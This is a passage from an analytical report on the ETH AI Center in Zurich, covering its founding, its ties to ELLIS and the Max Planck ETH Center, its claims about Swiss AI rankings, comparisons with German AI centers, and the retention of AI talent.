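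ETH presented no particular foreign center as a rival. The launch press release, which ELLIS republished, names none, and Krause said public acceptance would give a competitive advantage without specifying over whom. Ilic told SwissCore that he saw the center as "one that invites others", and Swissinfo reported that the center aimed to connect Europe's leading AI hotspots. The founders thus wanted to compete with other continents and treated European centers as partners.

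### The Max Planck ETH Center

ETH already had a joint center with a German institute. In 2015 it had founded the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. In May 2020 the partners extended it for five years. They added five million euros, bringing the total to ten million, according to a press release from the Max Planck institute. The funding came to about a million euros a year for a program with 24 full doctoral fellows and another six about to join, so the participating groups probably paid for much of the research themselves.

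The partnership had 51 members and associated members, 35 of them ETH professors, while the AI center opened five months later with 29 core members. ETH's AI researchers therefore already had a common organization, although they shared it with Germany and it concentrated on learning systems.

Bernhard Schölkopf, a Max Planck director in Tübingen who had co-founded the partnership, defended the extension in much the same terms ETH used for its own center in September. He expected investment in AI to grow, especially in the US and China, and wanted to prove that Europe could compete. He also said the partnership had inspired ELLIS, a larger network he had helped found.

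### When ELLIS began, and what it offered

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, links research sites that it calls units. ETH wrote that ELLIS began in December 2019 and had 17 sites. EPFL (2020) wrote that ELLIS was established in December 2018 and inaugurated 30 units in September 2020.

These dates refer to different events. ELLIS was founded on 6 December 2018 during NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford unit created as part of ELLIS effort*. At NeurIPS a year later, ELLIS announced its first 17 units, including one at ETH Zurich, and expected to launch them officially in April 2020 (ELLIS, 2019). The launch ceremony took place online on 15 September 2020, by which time there were 30 units in 14 countries, according to Cyber Valley's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions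 across Europe* (2020). The date ETH gave is when ELLIS accepted the ETH unit.

Krause led the Zurich unit. In the launch press release of October 2020, five weeks after the ceremony, ETH wrote that the AI center "will become part of" ELLIS. The future tense is puzzling, but most likely the center took over a membership that Krause and ETH already had.

According to ELLIS, every applicant for a unit had to commit at least 1.5 million euros a year of local funding for at least five years, and to reserve a fifth of it for exchanges, joint research programs and workshops. ETH must therefore have promised at least 7.5 million euros. This is the closest thing to a public budget for the center's early years, but it is a poor substitute because ETH made the promise for the ELLIS unit and may have counted money it was already spending. All 30 units together committed about 300 million euros, according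 to Aalto University's *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe*.

In return, the center's fellows got access to other laboratories. The center encouraged them to spend time at one of 29 partner institutes, including EPFL, about two hours away in Lausanne. Time abroad was optional for them but required for full fellows of the Max Planck ETH Center. ELLIS also started a Europe-wide doctoral program in December 2020, according to a timeline in a presentation (ELLIS, 2021).

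ELLIS also suited Switzerland politically because it is independent of the European Union, to which Switzerland does not belong, and accepts institutions from all over Europe. One of its purposes was to avoid a "brain-drain" of the best scientists to North America and China, according to SwissCore's *ELLIS launches thirty European AI research units*. But its organizers were happy to learn from North America. In a position paper, ELLIS (2020) pointed to Canada, which had set up a network of research fellows before it launched a national AI strategy.

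### The argument from European values

Krause gave the most explicit reason for competing when he argued that Europeans could shape AI by their values only if they led in the technology. When the ETH Board's interviewer asked what European values meant, he answered that Europeans think about how technology affects their economy and open society. His main example was privacy, which raises new questions about how to develop AI. He also named reliability, fairness and transparency.

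The argument assumes that whoever builds a technology decides what it is like. This is largely true. A hospital that buys a finished AI system can reject it, but cannot easily change what data the developers used or how they tested it. Krause's "only" is harder to defend, because governments can also shape technology by regulating it. The European Commission was preparing to regulate AI when the center opened, and its experts had already written guidelines for trustworthy AI. Krause could reply that regulators need people who understand the technology, and that a rule is of little use if nobody has worked out how to build a system that complies with it. That would justify strong European research, but not necessarily leadership.

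Most of these values are not unique to Europe either. People in California also want AI to be reliable and fair. Privacy is a better example of a European value, though Krause did not say which privacy problems the center would solve that American researchers would not work on.

Ilic made a more commercial case. He told SwissCore that Switzerland could contribute its reputation for trust and its many smaller firms. In an interview with Greater Zurich Area, he said that people associate Swiss products with quality, stability and neutrality, and that everyone expected the same from AI systems. But that reputation does not make a Swiss AI system reliable. The jaundice tool, which was developed in Switzerland, lost accuracy when researchers tried it on babies in Regensburg.

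He acknowledged that Switzerland lacked large technology companies and thought the country was sometimes too hesitant about new technology. These weaknesses also matter for Krause's argument, since a country can excel at research and still have little control over the products people use.

### How strong were Zurich and Switzerland?

To support its case, ETH cited Stanford University's AI Index for 2019, an annual collection of data on AI, as placing Switzerland second in the world for AI papers per inhabitant. But the ranking in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) covers only papers on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, and only those that researchers posted to one online preprint repository between 2015 and 2018. The same chapter has a separate count of AI journal articles per million people.

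Press reports on the 2019 AI Index disagreed about which country came first. ADTmag's *2019 AI Index Report Offers Comprehensive Look at State of AI Worldwide* (2019) put Singapore first and Switzerland second, while VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) put Israel first. The index itself lists Singapore, Switzerland, Australia and Israel in that order, which fits ADTmag's version and ETH's second place. VentureBeat also quoted an interviewee who thought it "way premature" to rank countries.

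Switzerland did therefore rank second, but the ranking reflected work across the country, including at EPFL, other universities and company laboratories, and it predated the center. Switzerland still ranks highly. In Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 index, Switzerland and Singapore lead the world with about 110 AI authors and inventors each per 100,000 inhabitants.

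Ilic went further, telling the agency Greater Zurich Area that the density of AI activities around Zurich "cannot be found anywhere else in the world". He did not say what counted as an activity, which makes the claim hard to check. In a January 2026 brochure, the agency was more modest, ranking Zurich second in Europe for the density of AI engineers and third for their number.

Switzerland compares even less well in broader counts of AI workers. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the think tank Interface, uses online professional profiles to estimate how many people work in AI, including many software and data specialists as well as researchers. It puts Switzerland at 3.25 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants, behind Ireland at 4.19 and Singapore at 6.94. Bengaluru, India, ranks first among cities. These figures date from several years after Ilic's remark, so they cannot refute it for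 2021, but nobody has published figures that support it either.

Companies come to Zurich for its researchers. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced offices there, Anthropic called the city a "top hub for research talent", according to Swissinfo. But both companies already had offices in London and Dublin, so they evidently did not think Zurich had everything they needed.

### Counting professors and comparing centers

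Greater Zurich Area also described the center as "one of the largest AI centers of its kind", citing more than 93 professorships, but named no other center and gave no figures for comparison. The comparison would have been difficult, as two centers in Germany show.

The state of Hesse presented its own AI center on 31 August 2020, seven weeks before the ETH AI Center opened. Thirteen universities founded it, with its main site in Darmstadt. According to TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the state was creating 20 additional professorships and providing 38 million euros for them over five years. The center would also set up a graduate school and offer AI courses to students in every department.

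The ELLIS Institute Tübingen came later and focuses on recruiting group leaders, who get money and freedom to pursue their own research. In 2022 the Hector Foundation announced 100 million euros for the institute, according to Cyber Valley's *2022* (2026). Celestine Mendler-Dünner, one of the first group leaders, said she could work on social questions in AI there without having to create immediate economic value.

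| Center | Start | Announced money | People | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck ETH Center | 2015 | 10 million euros up to 2025 | 51 members and associated members in 2020 | Doctorates with an adviser in each country |
| Hessian center | August 2020 | 38 million euros over five years | 22 founding members, 20 new professorships | Graduate school and AI courses for all departments |
| ETH AI Center | October 2020 | No published total | 29 core members, 102 affiliated professorships a year later | Fellowships with two supervisors |
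| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Announced in 2022 | 100 million euros | Newly recruited group leaders | Early-career researchers run their own groups |

The ETH AI Center had almost five times as many professors as the Hessian center, but Hesse created more new professorships, since the professors who joined the ETH AI Center already had chairs at ETH. Hesse's total would have been much higher than 22 if its thirteen universities had counted every professor interested in AI, as ETH did.

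The same person can also be counted more than once. Krause belongs to both the AI center and the Zurich unit of ELLIS. Metin Sitti, a Max Planck director in Stuttgart, became an affiliated professor at ETH in June 2020, so both Germany and Switzerland could count him. The number of affiliated professors mainly reflects how broadly a center defines membership. New positions and funding would be a fairer basis for a ranking, though the German figures are also announcements and don't measure the quality of the resulting research.

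ETH could bring in a hundred groups within a year because it did not have to hire anyone to lead them, and these groups already had students, equipment and problems to work on. Hesse had to find 20 good professors when universities and companies everywhere wanted such people, but it could be sure that the new professors would work on AI.

Two of the best-known university centers, both in North America, were older than ETH's. Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019, and Mila in Montreal grew out of a laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had founded in 1993. ETH's aims were not unusual either. A Hessian minister wanted AI to be responsible, transparent and non-discriminatory, which is close to what Krause and Ilic meant by trustworthy. The president of TU Darmstadt claimed "a pioneering role both nationally and internationally" for her center, much as Ilic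 did for his. The ETH AI Center's joint supervision across fields was more distinctive.

### Does Zurich keep its talent?

According to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026), Krause told the newspaper NZZ in October 2026 that a large share of the center's graduates go to big technology companies, which he considered a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty. In the longer quotation in ICTjournal's *Les géants américains de la tech à l'assaut des talents suisses* (2026), he said that when the best minds work for American companies, control of the technology ultimately lies in the United States.

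According to the NZZ, nobody has exact figures on how many graduates make this move. It is also unclear whom Krause was counting. The center's second doctoral fellow finished only in 2025, so Krause meant either a few fellows or, more probably, students from the members' groups as well. His admission is more credible than most of what the center's leaders have said about it, because he had good reason to say instead that its graduates were strengthening the Swiss economy.

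Many of these graduates stay in Zurich, where Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices, and some take jobs at these companies. Pascal Kaufmann, a founding member of the ETH Circle, complained to the NZZ that it is hard to hire someone when an American company thirty meters away offers several times the salary. Raphael Tobler, the president of the Swiss Startup Association, added that a lack of capital and willingness to take risks drives some Swiss AI start-ups to Silicon Valley. In 2020, Ilic had worried about the same reluctance to take risks.

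Switzerland as a whole gains more AI specialists than it loses. *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*, in Middle East AI News, reported that the country ranked fifth in the world for net migration of AI talent in 2025, based on LinkedIn data from the AI Index. Switzerland could still be losing a few outstanding people, but a net gain is hard to reconcile with a general brain drain.

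The think tank Interface found that the share of Switzerland's AI workforce with a Swiss university degree rose from 32.7 percent in 2024 to 35.8 percent in 2025, and took this as a sign of better retention. But the figure shows where people working in Switzerland studied, not how many graduates of Swiss universities stayed. It is also based on first degrees, so a fellow like Jakub Mačina, who studied in Bratislava before coming to ETH, would count as foreign-trained even if he spent the rest of his career in Zurich.

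People also move in the other direction. Mendler-Dünner said in 2026 that she would leave Tübingen that fall for a professorship at ETH. This was good for Zurich but a loss for a partner institute funded by a German foundation, and it shows that European centers compete for people even while they cooperate.

Ilic told Swissinfo in 2020 that the center would train people who live by its values and "take them with them when they go out into the world", which would make departures less worrying. An ETH graduate at Google might insist on more careful testing, but by Krause's reasoning, the company would still decide what to build. The center has also accepted money from Google, which gave it 500,000 francs in 2026, according to the NZZ.
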